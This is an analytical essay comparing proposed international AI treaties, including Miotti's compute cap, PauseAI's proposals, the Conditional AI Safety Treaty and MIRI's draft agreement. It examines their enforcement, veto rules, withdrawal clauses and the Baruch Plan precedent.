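The monitoring depends heavily on later negotiations. Article V requires each party to report the location and size of its large concentrations of AI chips to "relevant international authorities", which Miotti does not identify. The reporting has to allow others to check the declared sites and detect secret ones, but independent evaluators could enter a country only under a protocol that the parties promise to negotiate. In Article VI, the parties also promise to negotiate in good faith to create the agency, mainly to ensure that the treaty is effectively enforced. The agency would also adjust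 the thresholds and research how to control powerful AI. Miotti doesn't describe its board, its voting rule or its powers over a violator.

Miotti took some principles for the compute-cap treaty from the NPT, which also has no article on penalties. But the countries that agreed the NPT could assign inspections to the IAEA, which already existed, while the compute-cap treaty has no existing agency to rely on. The NPT is also a discouraging precedent for promises to negotiate in good faith, since its own promise on nuclear disarmament is still unfulfilled.

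The compute-cap treaty sets no consequence for a government that breaks the cap. Miotti also drew on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members can restrict a violator's rights and who bring especially grave cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council, but the treaty has no counterpart to those provisions. Its enforcement articles mostly concern what governments do at home. Under Article IV, for example, each government must prepare and regularly test emergency plans to stop a training run before or immediately after it crosses the threshold, or to withdraw access to a dangerous model. Such plans could work well against a reckless company, but they would not restrain a government that had ordered the training run.

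### Whether any article leads to the Security Council

Only Article II(5) names the Security Council. It has parties report to the Council any "individual or group" suspected of developing or using "highly dangerous" AI systems. This resembles a referral, but it targets people and organisations, and no agency has to make a finding first. A government could still use it against another government indirectly by reporting a company that the other government supports, and might even argue that a state laboratory is a "group". The reporting government would then have to show that the system was highly dangerous. Miotti doesn't define that term, so a training run slightly over the cap might not qualify.

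Article XII, which covers disputes about the treaty, offers a less direct route. It requires the governments involved to consult each other and try to settle the matter peacefully, through talks or any other method they choose. Miotti refers them to Article 33 of the UN Charter for possible methods, which include mediation, arbitration and court judgments. Because the parties must agree on the method, the accused government can refuse all of them.

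Under Article 37 of the UN Charter, parties that fail to settle a dispute likely to endanger international peace must refer it to the Security Council. But the Council could only recommend a solution, and any UN member could bring it such a dispute without a compute-cap treaty. The draft treaty's Article XII therefore adds a duty to talk but hardly any new means of pressure.

### A party that breaks the cap and withdraws

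Suppose a permanent member of the Security Council ratifies the treaty, then orders a state laboratory to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap. Training runs from 1 January to 31 March, and another party's intelligence service discovers it in February.

Unless the parties have already agreed on an agency or a protocol for evaluators, they have nobody to send to the data centre. Their leaders can exchange evidence over the hotline that Article VIII creates. The parties could also discuss the case in Geneva, where they meet at least once a year to review how the treaty is working. But the next meeting may be months away, and Miotti includes no procedure for the meeting to find a party noncompliant. In the meantime, each government decides for itself whether a violation has occurred.

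The other parties ask for consultations under Article XII, and the government refuses. The refusal breaks a second obligation, but the treaty sets no deadline after which the dispute would go to a court or an arbitrator. Some parties take the matter to the Security Council, where the government vetoes sanctions against itself.

On 1 March the government gives notice that it is leaving. Article XIII(5) lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The government must describe these events, but nobody else judges whether they justify withdrawal, so it could cite a rival's progress in AI. It can withdraw even while violating the treaty. Its withdrawal takes effect after six months, on 1 September.

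From April to August, the government illegally possesses a finished model. The treaty stops applying to the government in September, and nothing in the text requires a departing party to delete a model it trained illegally.

The remaining parties are still bound by the cap. If one of them gives notice on the same day as the violator, it may also train larger models from 1 September, five months after the violator finished. If it first waits to see whether the violator will change its mind, it falls further behind. Miotti may have wanted the six-month notice period to discourage hasty exits, but here it mainly delays the governments that kept to the cap.

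General treaty law offers a little help. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the other parties can respond to a serious breach by unanimously agreeing to suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or among all parties. A party especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any of the others can suspend its own obligations, a rule designed largely for disarmament treaties. An illegal training run by a leading AI country could well meet that test. A violator that left the treaty would remain legally responsible for what it did before leaving, but no court would automatically have the power to hear a case.

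These remedies free the other parties from the cap but don't stop the illegal training run or remove the model. The prospect of a renewed race may still deter a government from cheating, as under "trust but verify", but only if the others can detect the cheating. Under Miotti's text, the parties might never get reliable verification.

The withdrawal clause closely follows the NPT's, which requires a country to give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council. Miotti doubled the notice period to six months and had the notice go to the UN Secretary-General instead. Sending the notice to the Council would not get around the veto, but it would at least put the withdrawal before the body that can order sanctions. The other parties would probably benefit more from a clause letting them suspend the cap as soon as an agency found a violation, because they would not have to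 wait six months or argue over the Vienna Convention.

It may be unfair to expect this much from a template. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concedes that the technical details of an AI treaty are unclear but argues that governments could still negotiate one. In a reply to a comment, its author adds that the existing example treaties "won't go anywhere" and so won't determine what a real treaty contains. Diplomats could work out how to count FLOP later, but penalties are different because disagreement over them comes mostly from conflicting interests, which more technical work would not resolve. A template that omits penalties also gives governments little idea of what they would be agreeing to.

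### Bilge's commission and PauseAI's agency

Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, also from 2023, was another of Miotti's models. It would create an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission and a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, only the laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10^25. The lower limit would make some violations easy to recognise, since any larger run outside the laboratory would be illegal whatever its purpose. But Scholefield and colleagues mention no voting rule, penalty for governments or role for the Security Council in Bilge's plan. If the commission could not impose penalties, the other parties would be in about the same position as under Miotti's text, though with a clearer record of the violation.

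Miotti and Bilge later wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024) with Dave Kasten and James Newport. Scholefield and colleagues cite it on how to measure AI systems, not on how to punish violators. They say *A Narrow Path* favors training compute over the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) because compute is easier to monitor. This would help inspectors show that a training run had crossed a limit.

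The campaign group PauseAI has revised its proposal several times. The October 2024 version (PauseAI, 2024) called for an agency similar to the IAEA and a treaty signed by every UN member. The agency would approve deployments and any new training run above a certain size, perhaps one billion parameters. Developers could train systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee safety. PauseAI counted a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had more than 10^12 parameters, used more than 10^25 FLOP in training or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

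Requiring approval in advance makes violations easier to prove. Inspectors would only have to show that a large training run had gone ahead without permission, not that the model was dangerous. PauseAI suggested many ways to catch unapproved runs, including tracking chips, monitoring energy use, rewarding whistleblowers and inspecting chip factories. But it proposed no penalty for a government that trained a model without approval, gave the Security Council no role, and didn't explain how the agency's members would vote.

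The February 2025 version does discuss vetoes, but in treaty negotiations rather than in the Security Council. PauseAI (2025) complained that treaty-making is slow and "prone to vetoes", and called for a process that no single country could block. In the same list, it described American and Chinese involvement as crucial and asked for support from all countries. These goals are hard to combine because a treaty generally binds only the countries that accept it. If the treaty cannot work without the United States and China, either can block it by staying out.

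By April 2026 the group had proposed a veto of its own. Under PauseAI (2026), a "sufficiently large coalition" of countries could block the deployment of a superhuman AI system even if it was safe, and could object to the instructions or values its developers had given it. Disagreement in the Security Council lets a violator escape punishment, whereas disagreement under this proposal would keep a powerful system switched off, which is a much safer default. The proposal still depends on the developer's government respecting the decision.

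PauseAI also expects enforcement to become harder, warning that training a potentially superintelligent system could one day cost a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. Governments would then have far more potential violators to watch, although most would be private groups that a cooperative government could stop under its own laws. PauseAI's suggested responses include restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and limiting improvements in computer hardware.

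### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In March 2025, Rebecca Scholefield and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory and Samuel Martin, an independent researcher, published a review of earlier proposals that included one of their own. Unlike Miotti, they would let developers exceed a compute threshold under strict oversight and stop them only if the risk became too high.

Government-backed AI safety institutes (AISIs), such as Britain's, would set and revise the threshold. They or other public bodies would test each model above it during development, at intervals the institutes approved and with access to the model's inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes decided a model posed an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, governments would have to make sure its development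 paused.

In their abstract, Scholefield and colleagues give the international network of institutes "authority to pause development", but in their detailed recommendations, governments are ultimately responsible for enforcement, including pauses. Under those recommendations, an institute's decision would have little effect on a government that disagreed with it. They think inspections by an international institution may help reduce suspicion between countries, but they suggest no penalty for ignoring a pause.

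The institutes might also struggle to judge foreign models. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Ziosi and others suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction. Other institutes would then have to accept its results. The main evidence about an American model would come from an American institute, which may find it hard to stop a project that its own government considers vital. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five organisations that together did similar work.

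A finding of unacceptable risk would be easier to dispute than a finding that a training run had crossed a compute limit. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the science of evaluating models is immature, and that small changes to a prompt can noticeably alter a model's score. They also cite Luca Righetti's point that a model able to answer questions about biology can't necessarily help a non-expert make a biological weapon. A government that wanted to continue training could use that argument, much as some IAEA Board members called the evidence against Syria too weak. A treaty could instead require developers to show that risks stay below set levels, but nobody yet knows how to measure many of these risks.

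The practical difference could be small for the government that ordered the 10^25 FLOP run. The treaty would ideally cover military projects and would need both the United States and China as members, so the run should come under its rules. But the government's own institute would probably do the most sensitive tests, and if the institute found an unacceptable risk, the same government would be responsible for pausing the run. The other parties could protest, but Scholefield and colleagues propose no agreed response.

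Governments may be readier to join a conditional treaty because it lets development continue while the tests go well, and a government that expects to profit from its AI has less reason to leave. Scholefield and colleagues also reject the exemption that Bilge and others wanted for a joint laboratory, so the rules would apply to every project.

A review of earlier proposals finds wide support for compute thresholds and for using treaties to enforce them, but it doesn't discuss the Security Council or the veto. Its discussion of enforcement is mostly about how to verify compliance and persuade countries to join. It ranks customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible form of verification and hardware-based checks as the least feasible.

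They also cite a study by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement mechanisms. They consider trade and sharing AI's benefits the most promising of the incentives they examined. They expect trade restrictions to put strong pressure on other countries if the leading AI countries, such as the United States and China, adopt them together. This pressure would do much less to restrain either of those two, because it depends on both taking part.

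## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out consequences for a government that breaks the limits, which Miotti's draft and PauseAI's proposals leave open. The agreement has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and two of them deal with violations. A violator could face extra monitoring, the loss of its AI chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, military action. The Security Council has a role in enforcement, but the parties could act without it.

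All four authors belong to the technical governance team of MIRI, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. They think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could well wipe out humanity. If so, a penalty afterwards would be worthless, so they emphasise stopping a violator in time.

### Two founders and a limit on training

Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that the institute expects almost every other country to join. At first, these two governments would be the only members of the Executive Council, which would approve surprise inspections, set policy and the budget, and appoint a Director-General. The Director-General would run the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the technical rules. The two governments would also monitor each other through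 their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both governments everything it learns.

The main limits are these:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, possible monitoring |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
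| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to estimates in the draft agreement, they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be of little use for a prohibited run.

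The 10^24 limit is the same as Miotti's, but Miotti would also ban possession of larger models. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 such models as of mid-2025 and would let people keep running them. The United States and China could therefore join without switching off AI systems they already use, though their companies would have to stop training new ones above the limit.

The draft agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips, because a fixed limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. The Director-General could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

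### From a complaint to a penalty

Article XI lays down what happens when one party suspects another:

1. The concerned party notifies the other government, the Director-General and the Executive Council.
2. The accused government has to acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
3. If this does not settle the matter, the concerned party can ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate. It may also request a challenge inspection of the suspected site. If the Council approves one, the host government has to grant access within 24 hours.
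4. The Council shares relevant information that it holds. It may also ask the technical body to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a remedy.
5. If the Council determines that a violation occurred, it may require more monitoring or restrictions, require the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that parties take protective actions under Article XII.

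The determination in the fifth step is a finding of noncompliance, which Miotti's treaty does not include. The Council can then "require" monitoring and the surrender of chips, but it can only "call for" sanctions and "recommend" protective actions. Article XI sets no further penalty for a government that refuses to hand over its chips, so other governments would have to decide for themselves whether to pressure it.

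The five-day deadline is half the ten days the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a similar reply. Scher and colleagues hope the process is fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before acting on their own, but they set no deadline for the ruling. Arranging inspections could also take time, because both the accused government and the one that requested the inspection have to approve the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors to speed this up.

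### A possible referral to the United Nations

In their commentary on Article XI, Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends grave cases to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. They write that recommendations by the new Executive Council "may be similarly escalated".

The phrase creates no obligation, because it appears in the commentary rather than the article and doesn't specify who must escalate. A referral by the Executive Council would probably require both founders to agree. The phrase also gives individual governments no new power, since Article 35 of the UN Charter already lets any UN member bring a dangerous situation to the Security Council.

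The MIRI draft's referral provision is weaker than its precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article XII of the convention requires the conference of all member states to bring cases of particular gravity to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, and Article VIII requires the convention's Executive Council to do so when a case is also urgent. In the MIRI draft, all the parties meet only at a review conference every three years, and that conference has no power to refer cases.

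Article XII also mentions the Security Council. Except in emergencies, a party should first try measures milder than protective actions, such as trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. These are only examples, so a party could skip the appeal and still comply. If it did appeal and a permanent member vetoed action, it could cite the veto as evidence that it had run out of alternatives. Scher and colleagues do not discuss the veto, but under their draft it could make unilateral action easier to justify.

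### Whether each founder has a veto

According to Article III, "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members", and without consensus a proposal fails. Article X also requires consensus for challenge inspections. No article stops an accused member from taking part in the decision.

The draft agreement does not define "proactive", so a lawyer could argue that a ruling on a complaint is a reaction and so falls outside the rule. With two members, the argument would make no difference, because a simple majority of two is also two. A summary MIRI published in May 2026 describes the Executive Council as deciding by unanimous consensus, with no exception for disputes.

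Under the draft agreement, the United States and China could each block an inspection on its territory, a finding against itself, and any measure that depends on such a finding. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions, including an order to pause a training run.

The draft recreates the veto in a smaller body and at an earlier stage than in the nuclear system. Other governments can outvote a permanent member on the IAEA's Board, so the Board can put a violation on record even if the Security Council then fails to act. Under the MIRI draft, the accused founder could prevent the violation from being recorded.

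Making the accused member abstain would not fix this, because its main rival would then be the only judge, and neither government is likely to accept that. Adding members would help only if the voting rule changed, since consensus gives each new member a veto too. Scher and colleagues leave the membership to negotiation, but expect it might expand to countries with significant power or leverage over AI. If Britain, France and Russia joined under the consensus rule, the Executive Council would have the same five veto holders as the Security Council, without its ten elected members.

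MIRI's earlier *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem. It proposes an agency with a fifteen-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the Security Council have reserved seats, and the parties elect the other ten. Each member has one vote, and a majority decides on inspections and violations. With all fifteen voting, eight governments could send inspectors into the United States or find China in violation, even if that country objected.

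In the notes to that earlier draft, MIRI considered starting with only the United States and China, which would each give up less autonomy that way. The November version does this, arguing that decision-making should reflect who holds power over AI and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to agree to changes. MIRI is probably right that the two leading countries would find the new version easier to sign, but it is also much harder to enforce against either of them.

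Elsewhere in the draft, American and Chinese vetoes favour restraint, because disagreement stops an activity from going ahead. An inspector from either country can refuse any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, including one in the other founder's country. Either government can also block a transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between parties to the agreement. But if a government goes ahead anyway, disagreement protects it from enforcement.

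### Protective actions

Article XII gets around this deadlock by letting any single party take protective actions, such as cyber operations, chip seizures and military strikes on AI facilities, without asking the Executive Council first. The target may be a non-state actor or a state, including one that never joined the agreement or has withdrawn from it.

The acting government needs "credible evidence" that the target is engaged in activities aimed at superintelligence, or is about to be, in violation of the agreement's main limits. Article II makes intent easier to prove by presuming that any unauthorised AI development above the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. Evidence of an unauthorised training run above those limits would therefore be enough, even if the target said it was building a weather model. The draft does not specify how strong the evidence has to be or who checks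 it beforehand, so in practice the acting government would judge its own evidence.

They do include several safeguards against abuse:

- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, although in an emergency a party may skip the milder measures.
- The acting government must limit harm to civilians and essential services where practical.
- It may not use the action as a pretext to take territory, change a regime or seize resources.
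- It has to publish a statement, as soon as security permits, of what it is targeting, why, and what would make it stop.
- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, or once the target has surrendered or destroyed the chips.
- The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards and can treat a disproportionate one as a violation.

The public statement may be the most useful of these, because other governments could hold the attacker to its own conditions for stopping. The review is weaker than it looks, because a founder that had attacked someone could block a finding against itself. In practice, only the other parties would have much to fear from it.

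Parties also promise not to retaliate against "measured" protective actions or treat them as aggression. The scope of this promise again depends largely on who decides what counts as measured.

The legal basis for using force is doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the speed and scale of the threat may justify acting before it materialises. But Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers accept force against an attack that is clearly imminent, but a training run that might produce a dangerous system is a much harder case. A treaty can't create a new exception either, because Article 103 of the Charter gives members' Charter obligations priority over their other agreements. Parties might argue that each had consented in advance to action on its own territory, but that argument wouldn't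 cover a country that never signed.

Their precedents have similar weaknesses. Chapter VII lets the Security Council authorise force collectively, which is a poor model for a right that each government exercises alone. Scher and colleagues also cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the 2010 Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, which the United States and Israel reportedly carried out. They acknowledge that precedent shows only that governments can do something, not that it works. The IAEA lost most of its access to Iran after the 2025 strikes, and a coalition that bombed a data centre might find it just as hard to learn what the country did next.

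The draft agreement makes the threat of force explicit, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that many arms-control agreements leave it implicit. The institute thinks that an explicit threat deters better, and that putting it in the text makes it possible to attach conditions. The second argument seems the stronger to me only if somebody independent applies the conditions, and the draft does not provide for that.

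### A small country outside the agreement

Suppose a small country that has never joined the agreement smuggles in chips equivalent to 1,000 H100s and starts a training run that will pass 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days, by MIRI's figures.

Article XI does not help, because it covers complaints between parties and the country is not one. The Executive Council could propose a challenge inspection, but the country has never agreed to admit inspectors. That leaves outside pressure from the United States and China, which could cut off trade, freeze assets and ask the Security Council for sanctions. Britain, France or Russia could veto the request, but a referral could work if none of them cared to protect the country.

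Time is the greater difficulty. Sanctions on Iran came almost eleven months after the 2006 referral, and this training run would end in under two weeks. The coalition might notice the smuggled chips earlier, since Article I reserves such hardware for parties. But once training had begun, a party could reasonably call it an emergency and go straight to protective actions. The requirement to try milder measures first would therefore no longer apply in the cases that worry the authors most.

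If China protects the country, the Executive Council makes no recommendation and the Security Council passes no resolution, but the United States may still act alone under Article XII. China could reply that the action was not "measured" and that its promise not to retaliate does not apply. The Executive Council's review would then end without a ruling, because each founder could block the other's preferred conclusion.

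The draft is probably most effective when its two founders agree. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by them would be strong enough to bring other AI developers into the agreement or suppress their work. That strength depends on the founders' power and their shared fear of superintelligence, and hardly at all on the voting rules.

### A violation by a founder

Suppose instead that the United States government orders a training run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit, at a declared data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The case would be the same if the two countries swapped roles.

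Detection works well. The site is under continuous monitoring, and China quickly learns from the technical body that an unapproved run is under way. The technical body orders a pause, and the United States vetoes the order. China files a complaint under Article XI, which gives the United States 36 hours to acknowledge it. At the speed the authors assume, the run takes about 28 hours, so the model could exist before the first deadline passes. (With 1,000 chips, the same run would take almost four months, and the procedure would have more time to work.)

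China then asks the Executive Council for a finding, but the United States withholds its consent. At the Security Council, the United States vetoes sanctions against itself.

China could still impose its own sanctions or take protective actions. Article XII permits an attack on the data centre and forbids the United States to retaliate, but a Chinese leader would be unwise to trust a nuclear-armed country that had just broken the agreement to keep that promise. The decision would depend on what each side expected the other to do. Article XII therefore amounts to deterrence between the founders, although the agreement gives both sides better information and a line they have agreed not to cross.

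If another party cheated, leaving the agreement would be a poor remedy for China. Article XV requires twelve months' notice, during which a departing state must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It makes no exception for a state that leaves over another party's violation. China would probably do better to use the general law on serious treaty breaches to suspend its obligations.

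Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches that let either government permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. Another option is to build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. With these arrangements, a disagreement would lead to enforcement instead of blocking it, much as it did under snapback for sanctions on Iran, because the violator would need its rival's consent to keep computing. Article VII mentions remote deactivation but puts it under the Executive Council, where the violator could block it.

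A government could use a kill switch, or threaten to, when nobody had broken a rule. The technology is also not ready. The paper relies on an estimate that chip security that could resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop.

### Doubts, criticism and the 2026 summary

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. They present the draft as an end goal and outline a path that starts with small steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals.

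In its 2026 summary, MIRI answers the objection about political will by noting that many policies lack support until they suddenly gain it, for example after a crisis or a near miss. This is a fair reason to have a text ready. But frightened governments might not choose this text, and a crisis could equally persuade each of them to race.

The paper also expresses doubt that the agreement would last. It says the main threats are countries that stay outside the agreement and secret projects run by member governments, and that it is hard to predict how well its measures would work against either. A new way of building AI that needed far fewer chips would undermine most of the monitoring. Leaders who suspected a secret project might eventually have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

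Each of the two founders can block almost anything the coalition tries to do. Online critics overlook this when they ask why a superpower would hand power to a body from which it could never take it back. Their objection is much stronger for the other parties, which would accept inspections and limits from an Executive Council on which they have no vote. Under Article XIV, the Council can also amend the agreement without their consent. If they left, they would lose their large chip clusters. The proposal is to offer them security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and to impose sanctions if that did not persuade them.

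Critics have also called it politically unrealistic for a coalition to impose its rules on countries that never signed. Scher and colleagues would answer that a superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone, so an agreement that exempts non-signatories would not work. A government that thinks the danger is smaller or more distant has little reason to accept this argument. Scher and colleagues count on leaders coming to share their fears, and most of Article XII would be very hard to defend to leaders who did not.

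The draft outlines an exit plan, contrary to a further complaint that it has none. It suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and governments can control misuse. But it leaves the exact conditions open, and the decision would presumably fall to the Executive Council, where either founder could keep the restrictions in place indefinitely.

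MIRI's 2026 summary does not change the thresholds, the consensus rule or the right to take protective actions. It says the Executive Council will consist of the United States and China "initially and perhaps ultimately", so their two vetoes may be permanent. It also describes the Council as possibly a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes, which it could be when neither country is a party.

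## Proposals to remove the veto, from the Baruch Plan to AI

Under MIRI's draft agreement, each of the two founding parties would have a veto. By contrast, the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946, called for an international authority backed by punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could block. The negotiations failed within months, but few governments have addressed the veto so directly since. A campaign for an AI treaty has taken the plan's name.

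### Punishment without a veto

President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch started from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants had prepared for the State Department. The consultants thought inspections alone could not stop a government from building a bomb, so they wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work itself. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that none of them would be far ahead if the system collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

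Baruch wanted punishment as well. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech of 14 June to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, in which he asked governments to fix penalties in advance for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb
- possessing or separating material suitable for one
- seizing a plant that belonged to the authority or held its licence
- deliberately interfering with the authority's work
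- running a dangerous project without a licence

Baruch told the Commission that any plan for punishment had to address the veto, because the UN Charter let any of the five great powers block punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, though he asked for this only in atomic matters. His main argument was that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which he thought left too little time for a long debate. He did not say who would vote on a punishment or carry it out.

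Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls and penalties were working. Before that, the authority would survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who study the episode for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto". Although the plan would have abolished the formal veto for every country, the United States could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the process, having given up very little.

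### The Soviet reply and the December vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would handle scientific exchange and compliance, and the veto would apply to all of it. The United States was unlikely to agree, since it was the only country with atomic weapons.

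Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates received Baruch's speech warmly but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". On 30 December the Commission nevertheless adopted a report based on his plan by 10 votes to none. Kihss (1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and that Gromyko objected that removing the veto violated the Charter.

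The majority could not create the authority by itself, because the Commission could only make recommendations and a treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. In June 1948, long after the talks had failed, the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving the Commission's work.

### Whether the veto caused the failure

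Several prominent Americans thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the veto. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if atomic controls broke down between the great powers, cooperation in the UN would break down too, and a veto would make little difference. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued that once a treaty was in force, its other parties could respond to a violation however they liked, including by declaring war. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was "strategically irrelevant". They add that Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he could hardly compromise.

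The argument is convincing when the violator is a great power, since only pressure from other powerful countries could stop it, whatever the Council decided. It is weaker when a great power protects a smaller violator, because without a veto the Council could order every UN member to impose sanctions, which no group of treaty parties can do. Removing the veto in an AI treaty would therefore help most in cases like Syria's and least in a case against the United States or China.

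Historians give several larger reasons for the failure. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Soviet documents in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset Soviet armies in Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Any inspection scheme open enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to strike Soviet facilities. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the American administration was negotiating only for propaganda.

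The Soviet Union still had good reason to value its veto. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, and a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation expected any international control body to be American in practice. The December vote suggests he was right. In 1946, majority decisions would have harmed Soviet interests far more than American ones.

### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

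Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist, convened the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in July 2024 and launched it that December. It has ten member organisations, including PauseAI, and very little money. The comparison also has better-known supporters outside the Coalition. Guerreschi quotes Yoshua Bengio, for example, calling the Baruch Plan "an important avenue to explore".

In *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, Guerreschi blames the veto for the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan. He argues that approval by all five veto-holders should be the goal of treaty-making, not its starting point. Countries would begin outside the Security Council, in an assembly modelled on the 1787 convention that wrote the United States Constitution. No government could veto the result, but rich, populous and powerful countries would have more votes, at least for a fixed number of years. In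 *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, he suggests that as few as seven countries could start the process and that the charter would become binding once 65% of the participants had ratified it. The United States and China could join at any time, perhaps with somewhat more weight than the others.

The American precedent is less encouraging than he suggests. The Constitution took effect only among the states that ratified it. Rhode Island, the last to join, did not ratify until May 1790, soon after the Senate passed a bill to cut off its trade. Twelve states could put that kind of pressure on the smallest one, but in AI the most likely holdouts are the two largest economies in the world, and most of the assembly's members would depend on one or both of them.

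Guerreschi says much more about how to write the charter than about what happens to a government that violates it. His funding application, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, describes three bodies: an AI Safety Agency to "set and enforce" global standards, a public laboratory with several hundred billion dollars, and an agency for secure computing. The application lists no penalties, though he names a lack of support from the superpowers as one of the most likely causes of failure. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) found no political appetite for anything "remotely as elaborate" as an IAEA for AI, and the Coalition's proposed organisation would be far more elaborate than that.

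Guerreschi has since changed his strategy for winning consent. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, Guerreschi (2025) wrote that the world could not rely on the United States and China to define the treaty, because other countries would refuse to follow strict rules they had not helped to write. About a year later, he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that a treaty with 100 signatories would not matter without those two countries, and that everything was "in the hands of two men", Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

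The Coalition is now trying to reach about a dozen people who might persuade Trump, including JD Vance, Sam Altman and Steve Bannon. Guerreschi expects the president to want a historic achievement, lasting American economic leadership and safety for his family. He thinks Xi would be easier to persuade because Xi has repeatedly called for global AI governance. But China can support global governance and still refuse to let other governments punish it. The post doesn't specify a voting rule or penalty, and refers readers to a memo of more than 350 pages on how the treaty would work.

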